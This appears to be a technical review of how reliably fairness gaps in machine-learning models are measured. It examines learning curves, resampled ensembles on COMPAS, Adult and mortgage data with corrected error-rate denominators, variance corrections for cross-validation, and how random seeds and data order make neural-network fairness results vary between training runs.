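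| | Men | Women | Gap | Estimated gap with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 points | about 4 points |
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 points | about 8 points |

The false negative gap fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A developer who had constrained a model trained on 1,000 people would have given up accuracy to remove a gap that was partly due to a lack of data. The fitted curves suggest that more data would barely change the false positive gap.

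The remaining 4 points are less certain. One test set contains only about 235 high-earning women, and the published intervals for the two rates imply a range of about −1 to 13 points for the gap. Repeating the split 50 times reuses the same roughly 1,100 high-earning women in the dataset. By the standard error formula, a sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of about 3 points in either direction, not counting any error in the curve. The 40% fall is better supported, because it compares models tested on largely the same people.

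Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate the noise. Using each person's nearest neighbours in the data, they put it between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, which suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict. But another of their methods put the noise below 4% for men and below 3% for women. These bounds contradict each other, so the evidence for a difference in noise is weak.

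Splitting the data by occupation showed a wider gap among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The available variables may predict managers' pay better for men. If so, more detailed job categories would reduce the gap more than adding people to the training data would.

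### Hospital deaths and book ratings

The second experiment used nurses' and doctors' notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence, used the first 48 hours of notes to predict whether each patient would die in the hospital. Errors were lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3% of the data, and highest for patients recorded as "Other", who made up about 15%. White patients made up 71%, so groups with more data did not always have lower error. Error fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed.

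Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the curves suggested that more notes would not reduce them. The overall curves alone would not have revealed this. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead of more notes.

In the third experiment, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 Goodreads reviews, 18% of which were about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted limits were practically equal, at 0.0011 and 0.0013, which would make this a clear example of the first case in the table.

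But these limits are hard to believe. They imply that with enough reviews the error would fall by more than 99%, which would require the text to determine the rating almost perfectly, yet people who write much the same review may give four stars or five. The gap also remained at the largest training size. If β were 0.5, reducing the gap to a tenth would take a hundred times as many reviews.

### Why a long extrapolation is weak

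Curves with very different limits can fit the same observations. Between 1,000 and 10,000 training examples, 2n^(−0.5) + 0.10 and 0.467n^(−0.2) + 0.046 are never more than 0.4 points apart, but the first levels off at an error of 10% and the second at 4.6%. Ordinary scatter could hide the difference within the observed range, yet the limits are 5.4 points apart, which is more than the 4-point gap that Chen and colleagues estimated for false negatives. They acknowledge the problem and show, on artificial data with known noise, that the limits are hard to recover from smaller training sets.

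The power law is an assumption. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, says that it is premature to conclude that learning curves follow power laws and that exponential curves remain possible. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), Yan, Mohr and Viering measured curves for 24 types of model on 72 datasets. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape, for example because error rose with more data, and power laws fitted these curves much worse. The share was 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, the models in the income and hospital experiments, but 28% for a standard neural network. These curves measure overall error, and those for small groups are noisier.

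The ranking of groups can change as the dataset grows, even when each group's curve is a perfect power law. Chen and colleagues prove that two such curves can cross twice. For example, 100/n² + 1 and 50/n cross near n = 2 and again near n = 48. A ranking that holds at every size tested could therefore reverse at a larger one. The curves are safer for deciding whether doubling the dataset is worthwhile than for reporting what would happen with unlimited data.

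### Instability that more data does not remove

A person's prediction can also change from one model to the next, whether or not it is right. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2023) divide this instability into two parts in *An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness*. They trained 200 models, each on a random 80% of the training data, and recorded the probability each model gave each person. The epistemic part is the standard deviation of a person's probabilities across the models. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of those probabilities, where entropy is 0 for a probability of 0% or 100% and 1 for a probability of 50%.

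In one example, three models give one loan applicant probabilities of 0.2, 0.85 and 0.9, and another 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. Two of the three models approve each applicant, so a measure that only counts matching decisions gives both applicants the same score. It misses that the probabilities vary widely for the first applicant and are all close to 0.5 for the second.

Arif Khan and colleagues then trained logistic regressions on between 2,000 and 90,000 people from US census data. The epistemic part kept falling as the training data grew, while the aleatoric part levelled off at about 50,000 people. The difference in stability between the groups did not shrink. Across seven datasets, group differences in the epistemic part were at most 0.05, but differences in the aleatoric part reached 0.25 for bank customers and 0.29 for law students.

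The law school figure compares non-white women with everyone else, and much of it may reflect the difference in bar exam pass rates, which were 71% for non-white women and 91% for the others. A model that gave each person their group's pass rate would have an entropy of 0.86 for the first group and 0.45 for the second, a difference of about 0.4. The aleatoric part also depends on the model and its variables, so a plateau means that more of the same data will not help, though better variables might.

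### Removing people at random or from one group

All these curves rely on random subsampling, which shrinks every group in proportion, apart from chance variation. The curves therefore show the effect of having less data from the same population. Removing members of only one group also changes the population the model learns from, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

When Chen and colleagues randomly subsampled the book reviews, books by women had the larger error throughout. They then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. They used linear regression here instead of a random forest, so the changing mix of reviews may not explain the whole reversal. Even so, the reversal is not evidence that the original finding was due to chance.

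Researchers can also remove cases according to their outcome. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, kept between 10% and 100% of a disadvantaged group's favourable cases, and independently between 10% and 100% of its unfavourable ones. This gave 100 training sets per dataset. They repeated the procedure five times and left the test set unchanged. In the income data, about 10% of women earn over $50,000. Keeping a tenth of these women and all the other women would reduce that share to about 1%, so the model would learn that high-earning women are far rarer than they are.

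Many methods designed to reduce gaps became unstable under this treatment, and an ordinary logistic regression was often fairer. Three methods stayed stable: reweighing, an adaptive version of it, and exponentiated gradient, which trains under a fairness constraint. Reweighing gives each combination of group y and outcome s a weight of P(y)P(s)/P(y, s), so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data however many people are missing. Sharma and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the removal can shift the weighted error, but the bound is loose. With the income data's proportions, it allows a weighted error anywhere from about a thousandth of the original error to 57 times as large.

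Adding members of a group to the training data does not reliably improve accuracy for that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. For older patients in a set of chest X-rays, accuracy hardly changed. For skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10% lower when the training data contained no images from that source. One reason is that the groups share a model, and what it learns from one group's data can help it with another. *Representation Matters* (2021) therefore estimates each group's error from the number of training examples from that group and the size of the whole training set. Alloula and colleagues tried fits of this kind, but small changes in the data altered them substantially.

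New data may also come from a different population. Shen, Raji and Chen (*The Data Addition Dilemma*, 2024) found that combining medical data from different sources can lower accuracy both overall and for the worst-served group. Tan, Shen and Chen (*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, 2026) started with 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for white and black patients, but nearly all reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At other hospitals, some groups did worse even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some of these drops may be sampling noise.

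## COMPAS, Adult and mortgage data: results over thousands of resampled models

Researchers usually test a new method for fair classification on a few public datasets, and split each one into training and test data only a handful of times. Friedler and colleagues showed in *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning* (2019) that fairness scores vary strongly with the split, as Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues recount in *Uncertainty Matters* (2024). Barrainkua and colleagues saw the same in ten-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. They repeated this with 100 random splits of a German credit dataset, and the gap in true positive rates between age groups varied more than accuracy did.

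Cooper and colleagues trained several million models. They set aside 20% to 30% of each dataset for testing, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the rest, trained a model on each, and tested all 101 models on the same people. They did this for multiple splits of each dataset, usually ten. To isolate the effect of the training data, they kept the models' settings fixed and removed other sources of randomness where they could, so their results leave out most of the seed effects found in neural networks.

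Their datasets included COMPAS (6,167 defendants), Adult (30,162 people with complete census records) and 2017 mortgage applications from New York (244,107) and Texas (576,978). The COMPAS models were newly trained on the defendants' records, so their fairness gaps may differ from those of the commercial score that ProPublica examined.

### Self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues first asked how often the models agree about a person. Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same procedure, trained on different samples, give that person the same prediction. If B₀ of B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", the estimate is

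SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B−1)).

Ten models form 45 pairs. If eight flag a defendant and two do not, 16 pairs disagree, so self-consistency, the share of pairs that agree, is 29/45, or 0.64. It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly and the decision is effectively random.

The variance that Chen and colleagues use counts how often models differ from the majority prediction. Cooper and colleagues avoid comparing against the majority because it is unstable for a person on whom 101 models split 51 to 50. Self-consistency also does not depend on the true outcome, so a person can score 1 because every model makes the same mistake.

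For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test defendants had a self-consistency score below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. The distribution was almost the same for white and non-white defendants. In Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than predictions for women. Self-consistency also depended heavily on the type of model. Logistic regressions on COMPAS averaged 0.88, with overall error similar to that of the forests.

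### The published gaps

With logistic regression on COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report a false positive rate of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. The gap is 2.1 ± 1.8 points, where ± gives the standard deviation across the ten splits. With random forests on Adult, they report false negative rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, a gap of 6.3 ± 0.3 points that varies little across splits.

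For random forests on the New York mortgage data, overall error was 19.1% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 18.0% for others, and the appendix gives false negative rates of 9.0% and 8.6%. (The main text prints 10.1% and 9.4% instead, which are the false positive figures in the appendix.)

Cooper and colleagues conclude from results like these that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, with Adult as one of two exceptions. They suggest that other studies found larger gaps because each covered only a few models. Individual models did differ widely. One random forest on COMPAS misclassified 40.5% of non-white and 31.5% of white defendants, while another misclassified 35.2% and 42.2%. Their overall error rates were 37.4% and 37.6%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either.

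Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to the training data, but the test data probably contributed too. They list the three forests with the most extreme gaps in each direction on each measure. The three with the largest excess of errors for white defendants all came from one split, and the three with the largest excess of false positives for non-white defendants also shared a split. Three forests picked at random from the ten splits would share a split only 1% of the time. Some test sets seem to have produced lower error rates for one group whichever model was tested on them.

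### Checking the denominators

A more serious problem is that the published rates don't fit the paper's own definitions. The paper defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as the share of people with a negative true outcome whom the model flags. Overall error is then a weighted average of the false positive and false negative rates, so it must lie between them. But for non-white defendants the table lists these rates as 14.7% and 18.3%, and the overall error as 33.0%, which is their sum. Apart from rounding, the overall error equals the sum of the two rates for every group and dataset in the appendix.

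The figures must therefore be shares of the whole group. Of every 100 non-white defendants, about 15 were flagged but did not reoffend, and about 18 reoffended but were not flagged. This fits the appendix, which describes the bootstrap as averaging errors within each group without dividing by the number of people who did or did not reoffend.

Such shares depend on the base rate. A group with few reoffenders has few who could be missed, so its false negative share can be low even if the model misses most of them. The appendix contains enough information to recover the usual rates. If PR is the share of a group that the model flags, and FP and FN are the published shares, then

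base rate p = PR − FP + FN,

false positive rate = FP/(1−p), and false negative rate = FN/p.

For non-white defendants, the base rate p is 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3, or 48.9%, and the false positive rate is 14.7/51.1, or 29%. The base rate is about 39% for white defendants, and in Adult it is about 11% for women and 32% for men. All three types of model give the same base rates to within 0.2 points, as expected, because the base rate depends on the people, not the model. The 39% also matches the share of white defendants who reoffended in Chouldechova's account of the data.

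The converted rates below do not appear in the paper. They rest on its rounded averages and may be off by about a point.

| Data, model and error | Groups | Published figures | Gap | Converted rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression, false positives | non-white, white | 14.7%, 12.6% | 2.1 | 29%, 21% | 8 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, false negatives | non-white, white | 18.3%, 20.7% | −2.4 | 37%, 53% | −16 |
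| COMPAS, decision trees, false negatives | non-white, white | 19.9%, 19.6% | 0.3 | 41%, 51% | −10 |
| Adult, random forests, false positives | women, men | 3.7%, 9.7% | −6.0 | 4%, 14% | −10 |
| Adult, random forests, false negatives | women, men | 5.3%, 11.6% | −6.3 | 46%, 37% | 10 |
| New York mortgages, logistic regression, false positives | non-white, white | 11.3%, 11.5% | −0.2 | 38%, 54% | −16 |
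| New York mortgages, logistic regression, false negatives | non-white, white | 8.4%, 5.4% | 3.0 | 12%, 7% | 5 |

On COMPAS, the gaps grow to several times their published size. They are in the same directions as those ProPublica found for the commercial score, with more false alarms among non-white defendants and more missed reoffenders among white defendants. The conflict between this study and earlier work therefore seems to come more from the denominators than from the number of models.

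The published figures for Adult suggest that the models miss high-earning men more often than high-earning women, but only because the share of high earners is almost three times as large among men. Among actual high earners, the models miss women more often, by about 10 points. Chen and colleagues found the same direction in their own experiment. The published gap was stable across all ten splits, but its direction is wrong for the usual question about false negatives. Resampling could not have revealed this because every repetition used the same denominator.

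In the mortgage data, the "true outcome" is the lender's decision, so a false positive is an application that the lender rejected but the model would approve. Among rejected applicants in New York, the logistic regression would have approved 54% of white applicants and 38% of non-white ones. It isn't obvious which group this gap harms, because a model that reproduces past decisions more closely for one group may be reproducing unfair decisions.

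Some of the gaps remain small after the conversion. For predictions of credit-card default in Taiwan, the gaps between women and men stay below 2 points on both measures and for all three types of model. For New York mortgages, the gaps by sex stay below 3 points. Conversion can also shrink a gap. For logistic regressions predicting incomes in California, the false negative gap between men and women falls from 4.9 points to about 4. The claim that most benchmarks are close to fair may therefore hold for some of these datasets, but not for COMPAS or for New York mortgages by race. The equality in overall error on COMPAS is real, because that measure needs no conversion, but equal overall error can hide large and opposite gaps in the two kinds of error.

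The conversion also weakens the evidence that single COMPAS models are unfair in opposite directions. Of 1,010 random forests, the one with the largest excess of false positives for white defendants had published figures of 21.2% for white and 17.4% for non-white defendants. Using the average base rates, these become about 35% and 34%, almost no gap. For the forest at the other extreme, the published figures of 20.1% for non-white and 10.1% for white defendants become about 39% and 17%. These conversions are approximate because the base rates in each test set differ by a few points, but few if any of the forests can have given white defendants a clearly higher false positive rate. The gap in false positive rates therefore varied greatly in size but apparently not in direction, while the gap in overall error did vary in direction.

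### A model that can decline to predict

Cooper and colleagues propose a remedy for arbitrary predictions that adapts bagging, an established method of training many models on bootstrap samples and taking a majority vote. Their version works as follows:

1. Train 101 models on bootstrap samples of the training data.
2. For each new person, calculate the self-consistency of the 101 predictions.
3. If it is at least 0.75, return the majority prediction.
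4. Otherwise, make no prediction and leave the decision to some other process, such as a human.

With 101 models, the threshold of 0.75 requires at least 87 to agree. This can exclude many people, so a second version first stabilises the models by replacing each of the 101 with a majority vote of other models. The COMPAS and Adult experiments use 51 models per vote, or 5,151 in total.

| Random forests | Average single model | Abstaining ensemble | Two-stage ensemble |
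|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: no prediction (non-white, white) | none | 54%, 54% | 11%, 11% |
| COMPAS: error among the rest | 37%, 36% | 23%, 24% | 32%, 30% |
| Adult: no prediction (women, men) | none | 11%, 28% | 2%, 5% |
| Adult: error among the rest | 9%, 21% | 4%, 11% | 7%, 17% |

Computing time is modest, under an hour for the common datasets. The larger drawback is that the simple ensemble leaves more than half of COMPAS defendants without a prediction, and in Adult it leaves out men more than twice as often as women. Cooper and colleagues defend unequal abstention by arguing that an arbitrary prediction may be worse than none, but that depends on who decides instead. A judge who receives the hardest half of the cases could be inconsistent too, and nobody has measured the self-consistency of those decisions here.

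The fall in error is also smaller than it looks. In Adult, average error drops from 17% for single models to 8% for the people for whom the ensemble makes a prediction, but most of this improvement comes from leaving out difficult cases. Error would have been close to 40% for the people left out, and about 16% for everyone combined.

Cooper and colleagues report that the ensemble also improves fairness in Adult, because the published false negative gap falls from 6.3 to 4.1 points. After conversion, the gap widens from 10 to 17 points. Among high earners for whom the ensemble makes a prediction, it misses about 46% of women and 29% of men. On COMPAS, the converted gap between white and non-white reoffenders grows from about 12 points to 27. The COMPAS selection-rate gap, which needs no conversion, nearly doubles from 13 to 24 points. Removing uncertain cases made the remaining predictions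 more consistent and accurate, but less equal on these measures.

### An average that no defendant faces

Even with the usual denominators, a gap averaged over many models can mislead. Suppose half of the models a procedure produces have a 6-point false positive gap against group A, and the other half have the same gap against group B. The average gap is zero, but a court that adopts any one of these models will treat one group worse by 6 points. Cooper and colleagues subtract the groups' average rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel in this way. They acknowledge that the average they report for single models may not match the result of any one model.

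A court could come close to that average by drawing one of the models at random for each defendant. The expected gap would then be zero, but chance would openly decide the outcome for every defendant on whom the models disagree. An ensemble avoids this randomness, but the COMPAS and Adult results show that its gap can differ from the average of its members' gaps, so an auditor has to measure it separately.

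Averages over many models are still the right evidence for the narrower question of whether a method reduces unfairness. If a researcher tests a method on COMPAS against a single unconstrained model that happened to have a large gap, much of the apparent reduction could be due to chance. Comparing the averages of many constrained and unconstrained models would prevent that. The wide spread between single models is therefore a serious finding for this purpose, regardless of the denominators.

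Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) found less instability in *Through the Data Management Lens*, which compared 18 variants of 13 fair classification methods on three datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. They varied the size of the training set and how they partitioned the data, and concluded that most methods were stable and needed little data, with no significant trend across types of method.

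The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Islam and colleagues were mainly comparing methods, and a standard deviation of 2 points is small when two methods differ by 20 points, but large when the question is which direction a 2-point gap runs. Most of the methods they compared also try to enforce some form of fairness, while Cooper and colleagues trained ordinary models. Calling a method stable is of little use to an auditor without the standard deviation, because whether 2 points counts as stable depends on the gap being tested.

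### Why a thousand splits are not a thousand samples

Cooper and colleagues checked their COMPAS results with 100 splits and 1,001 bootstrap samples per split, training 100,100 logistic regressions in total. The group averages barely changed. For German Credit, they used 1,000 splits and trained 1,001,000 random forests, because estimates from fewer splits were too unstable. Only 690 people remained after they removed a category that combines single men with women who are not single. Average error was 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men, and they describe the groups as statistically equal.

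The million models are all trained and tested on the same 690 people, so their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the women in that sample happen to include unusually predictable borrowers, this affects every split. Ten-fold cross-validation has the same weakness. Any two of its models share eight-ninths of their training data, and each time an analyst re-splits the data, the ten test sets together contain the same people, each exactly once.

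Suppose S results each have variance ψ, and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

ψ × (1 + (S−1)ρ) / S.

If the results were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be ψ/S, which shrinks towards zero as S grows. With any positive correlation, the variance never falls below ρψ. Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the share of the data used for testing, which is 1/K in K-fold cross-validation. According to Barrainkua and colleagues, this approximation works well when the model is not too complex for the amount of training data, or when small changes in the data hardly affect the model.

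This reasoning leads to the correction given earlier, which multiplies the variance between splits by 1/S + q/p, where q is the test share and p is the training share. Correlated results lie closer together than independent ones, so the observed variance between splits estimates only ψ(1−ρ). Dividing the formula above by 1−ρ gives 1/S + ρ/(1−ρ), which becomes 1/S + q/p when ρ is set to q.

Applying the correction to the large checks changes which conclusions they can support. The figures below are based on the assumptions that a quarter of the data was used for testing and that the two groups' rates vary independently between splits.

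| Check | Gap | Standard deviation between splits | Standard error if splits were independent | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positives as published, 100 splits | 2.3 points | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| COMPAS, false positives converted, 100 splits | 8.5 points | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| German Credit, overall error, 1,000 splits | 0.9 points | 6.8 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

The converted COMPAS gap has a 95% interval of about 5 to 12 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to which defendants happened to be in the dataset. The German Credit interval runs from about −7 to 9 points, which is compatible with equal error rates or a substantial gap in either direction. Training another million models would not narrow this interval noticeably. Cooper and colleagues say that the dataset is too small to generalise from reliably.

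The correction treats every algorithm and group alike. The 100 repeated cross-validations by Barrainkua and colleagues suggest that this is wrong, since some methods were much more sensitive than others to how the data were split. Their Bayesian alternative describes what is known about each group's error rates as a probability distribution. They add one to each of the four counts in the group's confusion table, which treats all combinations of rates as equally plausible beforehand. They then draw many sets of plausible rates, simulate a new table from each, and calculate accuracy and the fairness gap from the simulated tables. Because both measures come from the same tables, the results show how they vary together.

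Cross-validation produces K tables per group, and adding them up would exaggerate how much information they contain. The method therefore divides the total by 1 + (K−1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 190 tested people count as 100. Barrainkua and colleagues estimate a separate correlation for each algorithm and group by comparing the variability of the algorithm's results with that of a reference algorithm for which Nadeau and Bengio's value is a reasonable approximation.

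To compare two algorithms, the analyst first decides which differences are too small to matter, for example 1 point of accuracy and 2 points of fairness gap. The method then gives the probability that the algorithms are practically equivalent on both measures. Barrainkua and colleagues report that such conclusions depend less on how the data are split than ordinary averages and standard deviations do. A 60% probability that one algorithm has the smaller gap is also harder to misread than a table with the winner in bold.

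The method still relies on an estimated correlation, since the true one cannot be determined from a single dataset. The starting assumption also matters for small groups. If 19 people from a group are tested over ten folds, dividing by 1.9 reduces them to 10, and adding one to each of the four counts adds the equivalent of 4 imaginary people. More than a quarter of the evidence about that group would then come from the assumption. COMPAS avoids this problem because it has thousands of defendants in each of the two broad categories used here, but "non-white" combines several groups, some of them small.

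## Retraining the same neural network: random seeds, data order and software

Two studies, from 2021 and 2023, traced the differences between training runs of the same neural network to the software and to the order of the training data. Later work has qualified both findings.

### Sixteen runs with one seed

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) tested 27 techniques for training image classifiers, including five ordinary baselines and 22 debiasing methods, which try to reduce gaps between groups. They trained a classifier with each technique 16 times, using the same images, settings, seed, hardware and software, and the gaps still differed between runs.

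| Task and method | Measure | Lowest run | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling faces as attractive, with a penalty on gender gaps | selection-rate gap | 27.3% | 39.9% | 2.9 points |
| Classifying objects, with a method that hides the group from the network | disparate impact | 21.3% | 33.1% | 3.5 points |
| Detecting smiles, with a method that removes gender information | disparate impact | 17.9% | 20.4% | 0.6 points |

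Disparate impact here means 1 minus the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one. If a model selects 40% of men and 32% of women, its disparate impact is 20%.

The range of 12.6 points in the first row is the largest in the study. On disparate impact, the median range across the 27 techniques was 1.8 points. Only three techniques exceeded 5 points, and one baseline gave the same result in all 16 runs. Even in the first row, the groups probably ranked the same way in every run, since the smallest gap was 27 points.

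In the third row, a small change in the gap was enough to change the verdict. The limit for disparate impact in a US legal case was 20%. One run met this limit and an identical run did not, even though the standard deviation was only 0.6 points, because the method's typical result was close to the limit.

Comparing methods on a single run each can also mislead. One experiment measured bias amplification, the difference between a group's share of the images that a model assigns to a class and its share of the images that belong there. The groups were colour and greyscale images, a stand-in for groups of people. A debiasing method scored 6.1% in one run, against 7.8% in a run of its baseline, so it appeared to help. Averaged over 16 runs, the method scored 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%, so it made bias amplification worse. The method's runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If its scores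 follow a normal distribution, about one run in six would score below the baseline's average.

A mistake of this kind was possible in 14 of the 154 comparisons between a debiasing method and its baseline. In 78% of them, the two sets of runs did not overlap, so comparing any one run from each set would have given the right direction. The risk is greatest for small improvements. Researchers at the time seldom checked for it, and only 11 of 32 papers on fairness in neural networks from 2016 to 2020 used several runs.

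The study's most extreme results were for single classes. For some objects in everyday photographs, disparate impact was 0% in one run and 100% in another. This can happen when a model rarely predicts a class. Three predictions for men and three for women may give a perfect score, while three for men and none for women give the worst possible score. In one baseline with such a swing, no class's selection-rate gap changed by more than 1.6 points.

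### How rounding grows into a different model

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics chip divides long sums among many parallel threads and combines their results in an order that depends on which threads finish first. Some software also times several routines before training and picks the fastest, which may differ between runs.

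Training can amplify these tiny differences because each update depends on the current weights. Over thousands of updates, a difference in the last digit can produce a different model. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced vastly different final weights. They also found that all the sources of randomness they tested made models differ to a similar degree, which makes sense if the instability of training matters more than the size of the first disturbance. A finished model no longer updates its weights, so a change in its arithmetic can alter only decisions close to the threshold.

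Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable result, as the 16 runs by Qian and colleagues show. Developers can also force the software to add numbers in a fixed order. In 2021 this slowed one baseline's training by about 18%, and some common operations had no repeatable version. Repeatable arithmetic helps in checking a published result, but it gives the developer the same arbitrary result every time and doesn't show how typical that result is.

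### Starting weights and data order

Ganesh and colleagues separated the two random choices that a seed usually controls. Their main task was to predict who earned at least $50,000 from US census data, using a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They measured the gap between women and men by average odds, the mean of the absolute differences in true and false positive rates.

Each network made 300 passes (epochs) through the training data, in a new random order each time. The researchers trained 50 networks with different starting weights and different data orders, 50 with only the starting weights varying, and 50 with only the order varying. The final gaps varied about as widely when only the order changed as when both changed, but much less when only the starting weights changed.

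They also recorded the gap after every epoch from 100 to 300 and correlated these sequences for each pair of runs. With data order fixed and starting weights varying, the average correlation was 0.94, so the gaps rose and fell at the same epochs. With starting weights fixed and data order varying, it was 0.04, so the gaps moved almost independently. For two other tasks, predicting employment and detecting smiles, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.92 with data order fixed, and 0.01 with starting weights fixed.

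The small spread of the final gaps is better evidence than the correlation of 0.94 that starting weights mattered little here. If one network's gap were always 5 points above another's, the two sequences would still correlate perfectly, so the correlation does not mean that data order explains 94% of the differences between finished models.

Data order has this effect because a network responds strongly to the last examples it has seen. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. Within one epoch the gaps converged to a small or a large value, depending on the sequence. One extra epoch, arranged so that its last batches had equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, narrowed the gap about as much as established debiasing methods did. When the last batches had three low earners for every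 high earner, the gap widened.

Both arrangements used exactly the same people, so an audit of the training data's composition would not reveal the difference. Some of the variation in these gaps must be real, because the gaps moved in the direction the researchers intended. Test-set noise, which *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* suggests can account for most of the variation between runs, would not do that.

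### Why the least represented group changes most

High-earning women were the smallest of the four gender and income groups in the census data. The share whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100 was almost twice as high among them as in any other group. The groups ranked in the same order on two separate estimates of the network's uncertainty.

One likely reason is that a small group's influence on training varies more from batch to batch. The network updates its weights after every batch of 128 people. A group that makes up 5% of the data would usually have between 2 and 11 members in a batch, so its influence on the weights can vary fivefold. A group that makes up half the data would usually have between 53 and 75, so its influence can vary by less than half. Each changed prediction also shifts a small group's rate more, because the group has fewer members.

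The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a group's size from the difficulty of classifying its members. High-earning women may also be harder to recognise than high-earning men if their recorded characteristics are more like those of low earners, and predictions for people near the decision threshold change easily.

### One run as a stand-in for many

If the most recent batches largely determine the gap, the end of each epoch in a single run is a little like the end of a new run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the gap after many late epochs of one run instead of training many networks. For a search over 50 models, this takes a fiftieth of the computation.

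To test the idea, they compared the final gaps of 200 separate runs with the gaps after epochs 100 to 300 of one run. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the two sets in the share of values below any cut-off. That difference was 0.07, with a p-value of 0.712. The p-value is the probability of a difference of at least 0.07 if both sets came from the same distribution. The paper describes it as the probability that they did, which is a common misreading.

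The agreement is encouraging but not very precise. With about 200 values in each set, the difference would have to reach roughly 0.14 to be significant. If 50% of separate runs and 60% of epochs had a gap below 5 points, the test would probably not detect the difference. The test also assumes that the values are independent, and successive epochs of one network may not be.

A larger limitation is that the split never changed, so neither set of gaps includes variation from who happened to be in the data. The batch counts in the paper imply a test set of about 39,000 people, which keeps sampling error fairly small. A gap measured on a hospital's 500 test patients could hardly move between epochs and still have a standard error of several points. An auditor who uses the shortcut still has to add that sampling uncertainty.

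The shortcut may also work less well for networks trained in other ways. Developers often reduce the learning rate, the size of each update, towards the end of training. Late epochs would then differ less from one another, while separate runs might still differ widely. No later study seems to test the shortcut directly, but several have examined the premise that data order dominates.

### Later evidence on data order

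Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found the same pattern in larger image networks. Changing the batch order made accuracy during training vary about as much as changing every source of randomness together. Changing only the starting weights, or only the random alterations to images, had very little effect, and the effect of rounding was negligible.

The finding that data order dominates seems to contradict Summers and Dinneen, who found that all sources of randomness had similar effects. But Ko and colleagues tracked overall accuracy from epoch to epoch, while Summers and Dinneen compared the finished models with each other. Two networks may have nearly the same accuracy at every epoch and still get different individuals wrong. Whether data order appears to dominate could therefore depend on the measure. Ko and colleagues also report that at higher learning rates, batch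 order adds more randomness than the starting weights do.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that data order and starting weights were equally influential when networks faced data unlike their training data. Neither affected accuracy on familiar data, but in the extreme case either could change accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90 percentage points. So if a model is audited at one hospital and then moved to another, stable results across training runs at the first would not show that the choice of run is harmless at the second.

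There is less evidence for language models, and it does not concern fairness. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes and describes training as largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Some of its smaller models are meant to vary only the data order or only the starting weights. Using these, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that data order may affect how different kinds of text contribute to learning somewhat more than starting weights do. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released runs do not fully match their description, including in their data order, so they are an unreliable basis for separating the two causes.

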